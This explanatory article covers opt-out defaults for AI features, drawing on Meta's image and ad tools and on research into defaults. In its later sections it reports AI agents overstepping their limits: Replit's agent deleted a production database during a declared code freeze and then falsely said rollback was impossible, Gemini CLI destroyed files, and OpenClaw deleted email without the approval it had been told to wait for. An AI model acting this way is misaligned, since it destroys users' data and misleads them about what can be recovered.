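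Meta had better filters from the start. It told Axios that the tool had protections against violent, sexual and defamatory images of real people. Filters like these are essential, but they only block certain kinds of harm. They would all allow the picture of the father as a pirate, which he objects to because nobody asked him.

### The argument that public posts already invite remixing

Meta could say that it added little to what people were already doing. Anyone can save a public photo, and image editors such as Photoshop have been around for decades. Users already turn each other's pictures into memes, and Instagram has long offered remixing. Some of these uses are valuable and shouldn't depend on consent, since politicians could block satire if they could veto every unflattering picture of themselves.

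That is a good argument against requiring consent for every altered picture. It is a weaker defence of building a photo-altering tool and switching it on for hundreds of millions of people, because the amount of abuse depends heavily on how much effort it takes.

More people are likely to alter a photo to humiliate someone when it takes less effort. Suppose 200,000 people see each photo a local councillor posts. If one viewer in a million would spend an evening in Photoshop to humiliate her, she can expect one altered picture for every five photos. If one in ten thousand would do it by typing a sentence, she can expect 20 for every photo. These rates are invented, but it is hard to believe that Grok's users would have made nearly as many sexualised pictures by hand.

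A tool built into the platform that hosts a photo makes it easier for a stranger to alter the photo and share the result. With ordinary software, the stranger has to find the picture, save it, open another program and post the result somewhere. Muse Image reduced the first few steps to typing a username. Grok also posted the result, where the woman's friends and colleagues were already looking at her photo.

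Meta's pictures didn't appear beside the original, which spared people that humiliation but made the pictures harder to discover. A woman might see an abusive reply from Grok within minutes and report it. Because Meta didn't notify people, she would learn about a generated picture only if somebody showed it to her, and by then it could have been circulating for weeks.

The argument that posting publicly implies consent is also strongest for public figures. An actor at a premiere expects strangers to joke about the pictures, but someone with 80 followers may have a public account only because she never changed the setting. Meta treated both accounts the same way, though it could have allowed satire of politicians without letting strangers alter ordinary users' holiday photos.

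### Why deleting a picture doesn't recall it

Removing the @-mention feature prevented new pictures of that kind but couldn't retrieve existing ones, which Meta had encouraged users to "download and share anywhere".

Asking recipients one by one to delete a picture rarely removes every copy. Suppose each of the forty people who received the cousin's cartoon pirate has a 90% chance of deleting it if asked. If they decide independently, the chance that all forty copies disappear is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. Any of the forty may also have forwarded the picture before being asked.

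Automatic matching works better on a large platform, which computes a short digital fingerprint of a picture it has removed and blocks uploads whose fingerprints match. Since May 2026 the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. These measures can stop an image from spreading on a site such as X, but they don't remove copies saved on people's phones, and the law doesn't cover edits that aren't intimate, such as one that turns someone into a pirate.

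Meta also adds an invisible watermark called Content Seal to images from the Meta AI app and website. It is designed to survive cropping, resizing and screenshots, so it could help Meta find copies on its own services. For most people, it is useful only for confirming that AI was involved in a picture they have already seen and wondered about. It doesn't alert the person depicted that the picture exists.

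Meta could help the people whose accounts its users tagged by telling them that someone used their photos. Each prompt named an account, so Meta should be able to identify the owners unless it has discarded its records. But PPC Land notes that Meta hasn't disclosed how many images people made or how many accounts they tagged. A notice wouldn't recall any images, but it would let owners look for copies, warn their families or report pictures that had turned up elsewhere.

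### What the EU's ban on nudification apps covers

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned "nudification" apps, which generate nude or sexual pictures of real people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers added it to the AI Act through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, according to The National Law Review (2026).

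Few people would defend an app made for undressing strangers, but general image editors are harder to judge because the same tool can also make harmless edits, such as removing a passerby from the background. The European Parliament's version of a ban, which it voted for in March, exempted systems with effective safeguards against creating undressed pictures of people. Under that approach, a company can offer a general editor if it makes a serious effort to prevent this use. X's first restriction only moved some requests behind a paywall, so it would be unlikely to qualify.

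The ban requires consent from the person in the picture, regardless of who owns the account, but only for intimate and sexual images. People will probably dispute whether it covers pictures that are degrading but not explicit.

The ban doesn't cover pictures of the father as a pirate, a stranger at a party she never attended, or a teacher holding a placard for a cause he hates. Other laws may help in some of these cases, since a false picture can be defamatory and EU data protection law applies to how Meta handles photos of identifiable people. But the ban doesn't require such features to be opt-in or people to be notified, and it has no rule on whether one setting may cover both remixing and depiction. Under the ban, Meta could bring back @-mentions in Europe, switched on for every adult with a public account, provided its filters blocked the sexual images.

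## Experiments on defaults: what failing to opt out shows

Companies often count an untouched setting as agreement, as Meta did with public Instagram accounts. Researchers have tested how well inaction indicates agreement by asking similar groups of people the same question and changing only what happens if they do nothing.

### One question asked in three ways

In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. They told one group to imagine moving to a state where nobody is a donor without signing up. Another group imagined a state where everybody is a donor unless they object. People in both groups could change their status with one click. A third group had no default and had to choose.

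| What happened if people did nothing | Share who agreed to be donors |
|---|---|
| They were not donors (opt-in) | 42% |
| They were donors (opt-out) | 82% |
| No default, so they had to choose | 79% |

The wording of the question produced the 40-point gap between the first two groups, so we can't treat the 82% as the share of people who wanted to be donors. Of 100 people like those in the experiment, about 42 would become donors and about 18 would refuse, even if they had to click to do so. The other 40 would keep whichever default they were given, assuming nobody picks an option just to defy the default. Judging by these two groups alone, the number who want to be donors could be anything from 42 to 82.

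In the group without a default, 79% said yes, so about 37 of the 40 people in every 100 who went along with either default were probably willing. The opt-out default was therefore close to what people wanted, but Johnson and Goldstein could tell only because they had also asked people directly. An AI photo filter could produce the same 40-point gap even if nearly all of those 40 people would refuse it when asked, and a company that switched the filter on for everyone would see only that 82% kept it.

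The experiment was small. With about 54 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 57 points.

Everyone in the experiment had at least read the question. A YouTuber who has never opened her channel's enhancement settings hasn't seen the choice they offer, so her unchanged setting is weaker evidence of consent than the experiment's 82%.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared countries. In Germany, which had an opt-in system, 12% of people had agreed to be donors. In neighbouring Austria, which had an opt-out system, the figure was 99.98%, but that included everyone who hadn't registered an objection. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person’s organs save lives?*, criticises the psychologist Dan Ariely for describing such figures as the share of people "willing to donate". The Austrian figure must include many people who had never thought about donation.

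The difference in actual donations was much smaller. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out system raised the number of deceased donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, an increase of about 16%. Families sometimes object, and doctors may hesitate to rely on a default. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a later review, treats presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses that hospitals also need the means to collect organs.

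### How large the effect usually is

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. On average, an opt-out default increased the choice of the preselected option by 0.68 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a medium-sized effect. For yes-or-no choices, the average gap between opt-out and opt-in was 27 percentage points.

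The results varied widely. Defaults had the expected effect in 46 of the 58 studies, no clear effect in ten, and the opposite effect in two. Chance differences between samples explained only about 2% of this variation. A platform therefore can't work out how many people want a feature by subtracting the average effect of 27 points from the share who leave it on.

Published studies may also exaggerate the effect, because journals prefer striking results. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. Filling in eight missing results raised their estimate to 0.80, but they urged caution because such checks can mislead when results vary this much.

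Researchers have since argued about publication bias in studies of nudges, which are changes in how people are offered a choice. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 of these studies and found an average effect size of 0.43. Maximilian Maier and colleagues adjusted the same data for publication bias and got 0.04, which is close to zero. Their estimate covers reminders, labels and other nudges as well as defaults, and they accepted that some nudges may work. It is still a good reason to suspect that the 27-point average is too high. If it is, an untouched setting is somewhat better evidence of agreement than the published studies suggest.

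The effect also depends on how long people have to decide. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, in which defaults helped most when people had to decide quickly. With more time, the advantage was trivial or absent. Someone hurrying to post a holiday photo while changing trains is closer to the group that had to decide quickly.

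### Why people keep the default

Psychologists usually give three reasons why people keep a default, and the reasons differ in how close they come to agreement.

One reason people keep a default is effort. Changing a setting takes time, and people who leave it alone to avoid the trouble haven't agreed to anything. Even a direct request may not get an answer. After the Netherlands set up a donor register in 1998, it sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register, in a country of 15.8 million, and the consent rate didn't change. A company that emails its users about a new AI feature should expect many of them to ignore the message too.

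People may also take the default as a recommendation. An advertiser might leave Meta's image tools on because she assumes Meta has tested them and knows what sells. This is the closest of the three reasons to agreement, because she has thought about the choice. But her trust is misplaced if Meta chose the default mainly to get more people using its AI. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research showing that defaults have less effect on people who distrust whoever set them.

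The third reason is that people treat the current state as normal and dislike losing what they have. A woman whose app has always brightened her photos might keep the filter on because turning it off feels like losing the brightness. If the app had never brightened them, she might have kept the filter off to avoid losing the natural colours.

To test these explanations, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how likely each study's design was to trigger each one. Defaults had larger effects in studies where people were likely to see them as a recommendation or as the current state. The researchers found no such link for effort, but few studies had varied it. Refusing took one click in Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, but it can take far more effort outside the laboratory. Chile used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity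 cards, and later required a notarised statement.

### When refusing takes more work than accepting

In one experiment, web users were more likely to accept cookie notices, which ask for permission to track them, when refusing took an extra step. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that showed them these notices as they browsed normally. Some notices offered "accept all" and "reject all" on the first page. Others offered only "accept all" there, so people had to open another page to refuse. Removing the reject button from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points.

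Participants stayed on the first page in 93% of cases, although seven of the eight designs had a link to more options. Most were young and university-educated, and the researchers recruited them mainly through a computer science mailing list. People who know less about computers would probably be no more likely to look past the first page.

The researchers also asked participants whether these answers matched their ideal settings. Among those who had sometimes accepted and sometimes refused, 11 somewhat agreed and 11 disagreed to some degree. Several blamed the design, and some felt the notice had forced them to accept.

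Ticking the boxes in advance has an even larger effect. Nouwens and colleagues describe an experiment by Christine Utz and colleagues in which acceptance rose from 0.16% to 83.55% when the options were preselected. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) reports that those experiments had over 80,000 users, so a small sample doesn't explain the gap. Neither acceptance rate is a believable measure of how many visitors wanted tracking.

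An opt-out hidden in a settings menu is harder to use than a button in a notice. For *It's a scavenger hunt* (2020), Habib, Pearman and colleagues asked 24 people to use privacy controls on nine websites, for example to stop targeted advertising or delete their data. Almost all needed help to find the control.

The researchers counted every click, scroll and ticked box. Participants took 26 actions on average to use controls in account settings, where the shortest route took nine. They took about 58 to use controls that a privacy policy described only in words, where the shortest route took just over nine. The participants knew that a control existed and had been asked to find it, whereas users of a photo app have to notice that something has changed before they start looking.

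Suppose 60 in 100 users don't want a feature that is on by default. If half of them notice it, and half of those find the switch, 15 will turn it off. The company can then truthfully announce that 85% of users keep the feature on, although only 40% want it.

### Meta's advertising tools

None of these experiments tested an AI feature that alters people's work, and there is little direct evidence on such features. Most of what is known about Meta's advertising tools comes from advertisers' complaints and Meta's replies, which can't be used to estimate how common the problems are. But they do provide evidence about what happens when a refusal doesn't last, which the experiments didn't examine.

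Advantage+ is Meta's set of AI tools for choosing who sees an advert, how to spend the budget and what the advert looks like. According to PPC Land, its changes to the adverts themselves were on by default in 2025. Some are small, such as adjusting the contrast, but an agency executive told Marketing Brew, a trade publication, that the software had stretched a picture of a client's patio until grass seemed to be growing on top of it.

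In October 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta had run an AI-generated picture of a cheerful grandmother in an armchair as an advert for True Classic, a clothing brand that usually targets men aged 30 to 45. The advert ran for three days before customers alerted the company, according to an extract in Briefly's *Meta's AI tools are going rogue*. Meta replied that advertisers who use its full image generation feature can review the pictures first, but True Classic said it had no chance to preview this one.

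Other advertisers told Business Insider that Meta had switched its automatic adjustments back on after they turned them off. Rok Hladnik, whose agency manages about $100 million a year of advertising on Meta, confirmed this, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta Advantage+ is forcing unwanted AI creative on brands*. His staff were setting aside several mornings a week to check that the adjustments were still off.

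Marketing Brew's *Meta's AI push has made its way into ad creative* (2026) reports two further complaints from that year. The clothing brand Snag Tights told its customers that if an advert had a "strange AI sheen", the company hadn't made it. The head of another agency, Formada Social, wrote that AI features came back on when her staff copied an advert they had already approved. Meta told the publication that advertisers can opt out of AI testing at any time, and that the tests involve only a small share of the times people see an advert.

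Meta has since confirmed part of what advertisers described. According to Marketing Brew's *How Meta’s AI push is changing ad creation* (2026), a spokesperson said that since March 2026 an advertiser's refusal has been saved for future campaigns "rather than returned to a default opt-in". So before March, an advertiser who turned the enhancements off in one campaign could find them on in the next, which would look as if the setting had turned itself back on. This doesn't explain why a switch would change within a single campaign. The cause there could be a bug, a new feature with its own switch or a colleague's mistake.

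Saving advertisers' opt-outs hasn't solved the problem. Gray (2026), in *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools*, reports that an Australian agency said in August that Meta sometimes added enhancements to adverts built before those features existed. Advertisers couldn't have refused these features when they approved the adverts. In November, Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s AI ads included unapproved discounts*, described reports that Meta's tools had posted discount offers even where advertisers had turned promotions off. A shop must then either honour a discount it didn't choose to offer or disappoint its customers.

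Rijo (2026), in *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*, reports that Meta's terms have also placed sole responsibility for these edits on advertisers since 30 October. Meta therefore chooses the default while advertisers bear the legal risk of mistakes, which gives Meta little reason to be careful.

When opt-outs lapse, a feature also looks more popular than it is. Suppose 30 in 100 advertisers turn a feature off, and each month it comes back on, unnoticed, for a fifth of those who still have it off. After three months, only about 15 will have it off (30 × 0.8³ ≈ 15.4). The share with the feature on will have risen from 70% to about 85% without anyone changing their mind.

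As with Instagram's generated titles, people who refuse can lose something they want to keep. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported in November that Meta had activated an AI feature in adverts that were already running, and that advertisers believed they would lose an advert's likes, comments and other engagement if they switched it off.

Hayley Owen of the agency Deutsch has in effect tried the opt-in version by encouraging clients to test Meta's AI tools for altering adverts. She told Marketing Brew that she hadn't yet found one who wanted to go ahead. Her clients are brands that have spent a lot of time on their image, so a small shop might answer differently. But if nobody had asked these clients and none had found the setting to turn the tools off, Meta would have counted them all as users.

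Meta could find out how many advertisers want the tools. Meta (2025) tells developers that adverts created through its programming interface get an enhancement only if the developer sets it to "opt-in" for each new advert. Meta must therefore know how often these advertisers choose each enhancement when it is off by default. These advertisers are probably larger and more technical than most, so a fairer test would follow Johnson and Goldstein in randomly assigning new advertisers to opt-in, opt-out or a direct question.

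### The case for having a default

Software has to do something before anyone has answered, so it needs a default. Leaving the work alone is also a default, and it too can go against people's wishes. In the organ-donation experiment, the share of people who agreed to donate was 37 points lower under an opt-in default than among people who had to choose, and only 3 points higher under an opt-out default.

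A company with similar evidence about an AI feature would have a reasonable case for switching it on if mistakes do little harm. If 79% of people say yes when asked directly, p is 0.79. That is above the 0.6 threshold for changes that people notice and can easily undo, but well below the 0.98 threshold for changes that half of them never notice.

Some people have no preference for a company to discover. When Virginia required people to say whether they would be organ donors, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided. A platform still has to either alter such people's work or leave it alone. Leaving it alone is usually safer, since they can accept the feature later, and nobody will have seen a version they might have disliked.

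Opt-in can also leave useful features unused. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which employees were 50% more likely to join a retirement savings scheme if their employer enrolled them automatically. Many of those who hadn't signed up on their own presumably wanted a pension but never got round to it. Similarly, the owner of a small shop might benefit from having her pictures cropped to fit a phone screen but never find the setting.

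Meta says, citing its own data, that automation in its advertising tools gives most advertisers stronger results. This may well be true of choosing audiences and dividing up budgets, where some marketers told Marketing Brew they had seen gains. But one of them, Daniel Johnson of We Scale Startups, consistently got worse results from Meta's tools for making adverts than from other software. Sales figures may also fail to reflect slower damage. The chief executive of Snag Tights worried that customers would feel cheated by AI pictures of products that didn't exist.

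The comparison with pensions is also weaker for features that alter what people publish. An employer who enrols someone in a pension scheme puts her money aside for her, but an advertising platform that redraws the handbag in an advertiser's picture makes a claim to the public in the advertiser's name.

The most familiar argument against opt-in is that asking interrupts people. *No, I Don't Want to Restyle My Photo With AI* (gen-ai.news, 2026) summarises an October 2026 complaint by the photography site PetaPixel about a "Restyle with AI" prompt that WhatsApp had begun showing people as they shared photos. WhatsApp was asking before it changed anything, which is what critics of default alterations usually want, but most people sharing a photo just want to send it.

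The time people spend on such prompts adds up quickly. If this one appeared for every photo, someone who sends 20 photos a week would see it 1,040 times a year and, at three seconds each, spend 52 minutes dismissing it.

Constant prompts also make the answers less reliable. Participants in the cookie study complained that the notices were frustrating and tiring, and the four who always accepted gave reasons such as wanting the window to go away. Approval prompts for AI agents carry the same risk, since a person who approves fifty commands in a row may stop reading them.

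WhatsApp could avoid most of the annoyance by putting the restyling tool in a menu for people to open when they want it. If a feature does need an answer, the app can ask once, during setup, when the person has time to think.

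## AI agents that destroyed users' files, and the rules developers set

When people ask an AI agent to fix a program or tidy a folder, they agree to some changes but rarely specify which, so the agent has to infer what they allow. In two incidents in July 2025, agents destroyed data that their users expected to keep. In early 2026, another agent deleted email after its user had told it to wait for her approval.

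### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. In July 2025 he was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs from plain-English instructions. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the program. He had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" them, according to SFist (2025).

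The agent then deleted his production database, which held the app's live records. According to an account on SaaStr, the agent "panicked" when database queries came back empty and ran destructive commands. Empty results often have a harmless cause, such as querying the wrong table, and a careful programmer would check for one before changing anything.

The word "panicked" came from the agent's own messages, which also called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment". These messages are poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model asked to explain an earlier command writes a plausible explanation but may have no reliable record of what led to it.

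SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters, and it argues that Replit's design made a code freeze impossible to enforce. The freeze was only text in a conversation and did not change the agent's access to the database. SaaStr also questions whether it was partly to blame, because it had not realized that the preview and development versions of its app shared a database.

Lemkin asked whether he could roll the database back to an earlier state. The agent replied that this was impossible because it had destroyed every version. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. The Stack points out that Replit had already explained in its quick-start guide that a rollback covers database changes.

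The agent's false answer could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. A rollback discards every change made since the saved state, including the user's own edits. If Lemkin had believed the agent and spent a week rebuilding his records by hand, a later rollback would have erased that work.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. Fortune (2025) reports that the company began automatically separating development databases from production ones and built a "planning-only" mode in which users can discuss changes without risking their live code. Separation is a much better remedy than another warning to the agent, because an agent with no access to the production database can't delete it, even if it mishandles an instruction.

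Replit also lets customers restore production databases, but Replit's *Data recovery* lists only seven days of history on its Core plan. A customer on that plan who notices missing records more than seven days after losing them can't restore them this way.

### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

A few days after Lemkin's posts, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta tried out Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs commands on the user's computer. According to LatestLY, he asked it to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one called "anuraag_xyz project".

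The command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had worked. The AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1178* records that the agent then overwrote every file but one as it moved them.

A move command needs a file and a destination. If the destination is an existing folder, the computer puts the file inside it. If nothing has that name yet, many move commands treat it as a new name for the file. Suppose a user has three files, and an agent wrongly assumes that it has created a folder called "project":

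| Command | What the agent expects | What happens | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the folder "project" | An empty folder | The command fails | notes, plan, budget |
| Move notes to "project" | notes goes into the folder | notes becomes a file named "project" | plan, budget, "project" (holding the notes) |
| Move plan to "project" | plan joins it | plan takes the name "project" and replaces the notes | budget, "project" (holding the plan) |
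| Move budget to "project" | budget joins them | budget takes the name and replaces the plan | "project" (holding the budget) |

When an agent moves files one at a time to a folder that doesn't exist, each file can be renamed to the folder's name and replace the one before it. Only the last file survives, under the wrong name, so a user with 100 files would lose 99. The computer may report success after every move, since renaming a file is an ordinary operation. The damage also depends on which command the agent uses and how, because some move commands ask before they replace a file, and many refuse to move several files at once to a name that isn't a folder.

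Gupta blamed the lack of a checking step, according to dev.ua. After trying to create the folder, the agent could have listed the surrounding folder's contents, seen that "project" wasn't there and stopped. It could also have copied the files and deleted the originals only after checking the copies. Copying to the missing folder would have gone wrong in the same way, but the originals would have survived.

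Asking Gupta for permission would probably not have saved his files. If the agent had asked whether to move them into the new folder, he would have said yes, because he wanted them moved and would have assumed, as the agent did, that the folder existed.

Gemini CLI tried to reverse the moves, failed, and then wrote, "I have completely and catastrophically failed you." Replit's agent had described its mistake just as dramatically, but Lemkin's data was recoverable. Users therefore can't tell from an agent's apology whether they can get anything back. The safer course is to stop the agent, look for backups and read the service's recovery instructions.

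### Yue's inbox and the forgotten instruction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how an agent had started deleting her email. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer. She had asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. She sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer to halt it.

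The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue thought the size of her real inbox had triggered compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the software compacts it by replacing the older part with a summary. By her account, the summary left out her instruction to wait.

An instruction in a conversation is a weak safeguard if the software can drop it, and a short test won't reveal the problem if it appears only in long conversations. Restricting the agent's access is much more reliable. If Yue had let OpenClaw read her email but not delete it, the agent couldn't have deleted any messages even if it dropped her instruction.

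The three agents had different gaps between what their users wanted and what they could do:

| | Replit's agent | Gemini CLI | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user asked for | Help with an app, and no changes during the freeze | Files moved to a new folder | Suggestions, and no action without approval |
| What the agent had the access to do | Delete the live database | Overwrite files | Delete email |
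| What the agent got wrong | It took destructive action after empty query results | It acted as though the folder existed | It acted as though it had approval |
| What survived or came back | The database, through a rollback | One file | Messages it hadn't reached, and perhaps others from the bin |

Only Gupta had asked for the kind of action that did the damage. Stating more clearly what the agent was allowed to do would not have helped him, and Lemkin and Yue had already stated clear limits.

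### How OpenAI limits what an agent may do

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added rules for agents to it in September 2025, two months after Lemkin and Gupta lost their data. OpenAI's summaries of later updates, the latest from August 2026, mention no change to those rules.

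The October 2025 text (OpenAI, 2025) requires an agent to keep within a scope it shares with the user. The scope covers what the agent may try to achieve, how much time, money or access it may use, and when it has to pause. A product setting can establish the scope, as when a programmer turns on "auto-apply code", or the agent can propose one in conversation. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant replies with the dates, the hotel's location and a spending limit of $4,000 before booking anything.

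An agent must ask for a wider scope rather than exceed the one it has, even if exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest. The scope must also include a time limit, after which the agent stops until somebody confirms a new one. If an agent hands part of the job to another agent, the same limits apply to both.

OpenAI wants agents acting within their scope to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones". It uses the term broadly, to cover purchases, emails and deleted files as well as changes that the task didn't call for. An agent should prefer steps that it can undo over steps that the user would have to undo. Before a step that nobody can undo, it should consider making a backup or doing a dry run, a rehearsal that changes nothing. It should also keep a clear record of what it does.

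OpenAI's example of good behaviour is close to what Yue wanted. A user asks an assistant to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and delete six months of old promotional emails. The assistant offers to show her the list of newsletters first, and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them.

She did ask for deletion, but she named a category, and the assistant has to decide which messages belong in it. Suppose it picks out 3,000 emails and is right about 99 in 100. Deleting them would destroy 30 that she might want, perhaps including a plane ticket that looks like an airline's advert. Archiving clears her inbox just as well and keeps all 30. It frees no storage, though, so someone with a full mailbox could reasonably insist on deletion.

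OpenAI tells its models to avoid trivial questions and to assume that users have much the same preferences as an average, reasonable person. It warns that users who have to confirm trivial actions may start confirming everything out of habit. In a later explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI describes agents as filling in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

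### Anthropic's reliance on judgement

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude AI models, published in January 2026, sets out fewer procedures than the Model Spec and leaves more to Claude's judgement. Under it, Claude should interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally, and stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do.

Anthropic recognises that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks. It wants Claude to look for ways to avoid the delay, such as sending a question and continuing with other work, or making choices that people can easily see and reverse. But Claude should take special care with destructive actions, because a pause is usually most likely to be worth the time just before one.

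OpenAI and Anthropic both try to avoid having to choose between pestering users and guessing. OpenAI's shared scope reduces the number of questions, since one answer at the start can settle many later decisions. Anthropic's approach reduces the burden of each question (d in the earlier calculation) by letting work continue while the agent waits for an answer. Both also reduce the harm of a wrong guess (c) by favouring steps that people can reverse.

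Suppose an agent is sorting 10,000 family photos and finds 400 that look like duplicates. Under OpenAI's rules, it might ask at the start what to do with duplicates. Under Anthropic's, it could put the 400 in a separate folder, ask about them and sort the other 9,600 while it waits. Setting the photos aside works better if nobody expected duplicates. Asking at the start is better if a wrong assumption would spoil the whole job, such as sorting by date when the family wanted the photos sorted by person.

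OpenAI's rule on scope covers Lemkin's case, since deleting a database during a freeze was outside anything he had agreed to. Anthropic's advice might have helped Yue more, because a model trained to pause before deleting hundreds of messages doesn't need her instruction to be in the summary. It isn't clear that either approach would have saved Gupta's files, because an agent that doesn't detect that it is about to destroy something has no reason to pause or make a backup.

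These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and how closely the models follow them depends on how well the training works. OpenAI acknowledges that the models in its products don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. For a user with a live database, written rules therefore supplement limits on the agent's access.

### How many actions nobody can undo

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how often agents take irreversible steps. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as editing a file, searching a database or sending a message. Because privacy limits restricted what its staff could read, Anthropic had Claude classify each call from its context, including the preceding conversation.

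Claude classified 0.8% of the sampled calls, about 8,000, as irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Anthropic found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

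The 0.8% figure is reassuring about a typical call but less so about a typical task. Suppose an agent edits a sales letter 199 times and then emails it to a customer. Only 0.5% of its calls are irreversible, but it can't take back the email. Anthropic notes that its sample gives extra weight to jobs with many steps, such as programming, which made up nearly half of the calls.

If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task of 50 calls would have about a 33% chance (1 − 0.992^50) of including at least one irreversible call. The real figure is likely to be lower, because irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work. An agent may make them all day when answering customers' emails but never when testing code on a spare computer.

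Even a small share of irreversible calls adds up across many users. If a company's agents made a million calls a day, about 8,000 would be irreversible at Anthropic's rate. Most would be what somebody wanted, but if one in a thousand of those were a mistake, the company would have eight mistakes a day that it couldn't reverse.

### What Claude's classification can miss

Whether a person can undo an action often depends on facts outside the conversation. A deleted file is easy to restore if a backup exists and may be gone permanently if it doesn't, but the command is the same in both cases. Anthropic's classification also doesn't separate real work from tests, so some of the most alarming calls in the sample may have harmed nobody.

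The Gemini CLI incident shows how the method could miss a dangerous call. "Move plan to project" looks reversible, since a person can normally move a file back, but here it destroyed data only because an earlier command had failed. Anthropic analysed the calls in its sample individually and couldn't reconstruct how they combined over time. Claude could see the earlier conversation, but it would have had to detect the failed command that Gemini CLI had missed.

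Replit's agent made the opposite error when it said a deleted database could not be recovered, although it could. A classifier that relied on that message would wrongly count the deletion as irreversible.

Even a few misclassifications can change the estimate substantially when the category is rare. If Claude classifies eight of 1,000 calls as irreversible, the estimated share is 0.8%. The true share would be 0.4% if four of those were false alarms and it missed none, or 1.6% if all eight were correct but it missed another eight. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, so the errors may be smaller. Its figure suggests that irreversible calls are uncommon, but it is not a precise rate.

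### Approving actions or watching for trouble

Anthropic also studied how people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. New users let it act without approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. These experienced users also interrupted it more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

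Anthropic interprets this as people moving from checking each of the agent's steps to watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

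Based on these findings, Anthropic argues against rules that would make people approve every action, because it expects them to cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The argument is convincing for a long programming job in which each edit is easy to inspect and reverse. But interrupting an agent works only if someone can notice the damage in time and the agent stops when told to. A single command can delete a database before anyone has read the command, and Yue couldn't stop her agent from her phone even though she was watching it.

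A product could ask for approval only before irreversible actions. At Anthropic's rate, users would see about eight requests in every 1,000 calls, few enough that they might read them. This would protect a live database or an inbox if the product enforced the pause rather than relying on an instruction in the conversation. It wouldn't have protected Gupta, whose agent was only moving files.

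## Systems that make an agent's changes undoable

Asking users before irreversible actions doesn't help when a destructive action looks harmless, as the file moves did in the Gemini CLI incident. Developers have therefore built systems that keep the earlier version of whatever an agent changes, so people can restore it even if nobody foresaw the mistake. These systems differ mainly in which changes they record.

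### One file in three systems

Suppose a baker keeps her website in a folder on her computer. The menu file lists sourdough at £4, with the allergens underneath. She asks an agent to raise the price to £5. The agent changes the price with its editing tool and then runs a tidy-up script, which unexpectedly deletes the allergen line. She wants to keep the new price and restore the deleted line.

The simplest system is a log of file operations. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes one in OpenDev, an open-source programming agent. Before OpenDev's own tools change or delete a file, the log saves its contents, and an undo command reverses the latest operation. The log keeps the last 50 operations. But the agent can also run shell commands and scripts, which can change files without the log recording it. Suppose the agent uses one of OpenDev's tools to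 change a price on a baker's menu, then runs a script that removes the allergen line. The log has only the copy from before the price change, so restoring it brings back both the allergen line and the old price. If the agent had only run the script, the log would have no copy to restore.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's rewind feature covers direct edits by Claude's editing tools but not changes made by shell commands. Anthropic's *File checkpointing*, which covers agents that developers build with its software kit, describes one exception, in which rewinding can reverse a shell command's change to a file if an editing tool had also modified that file.

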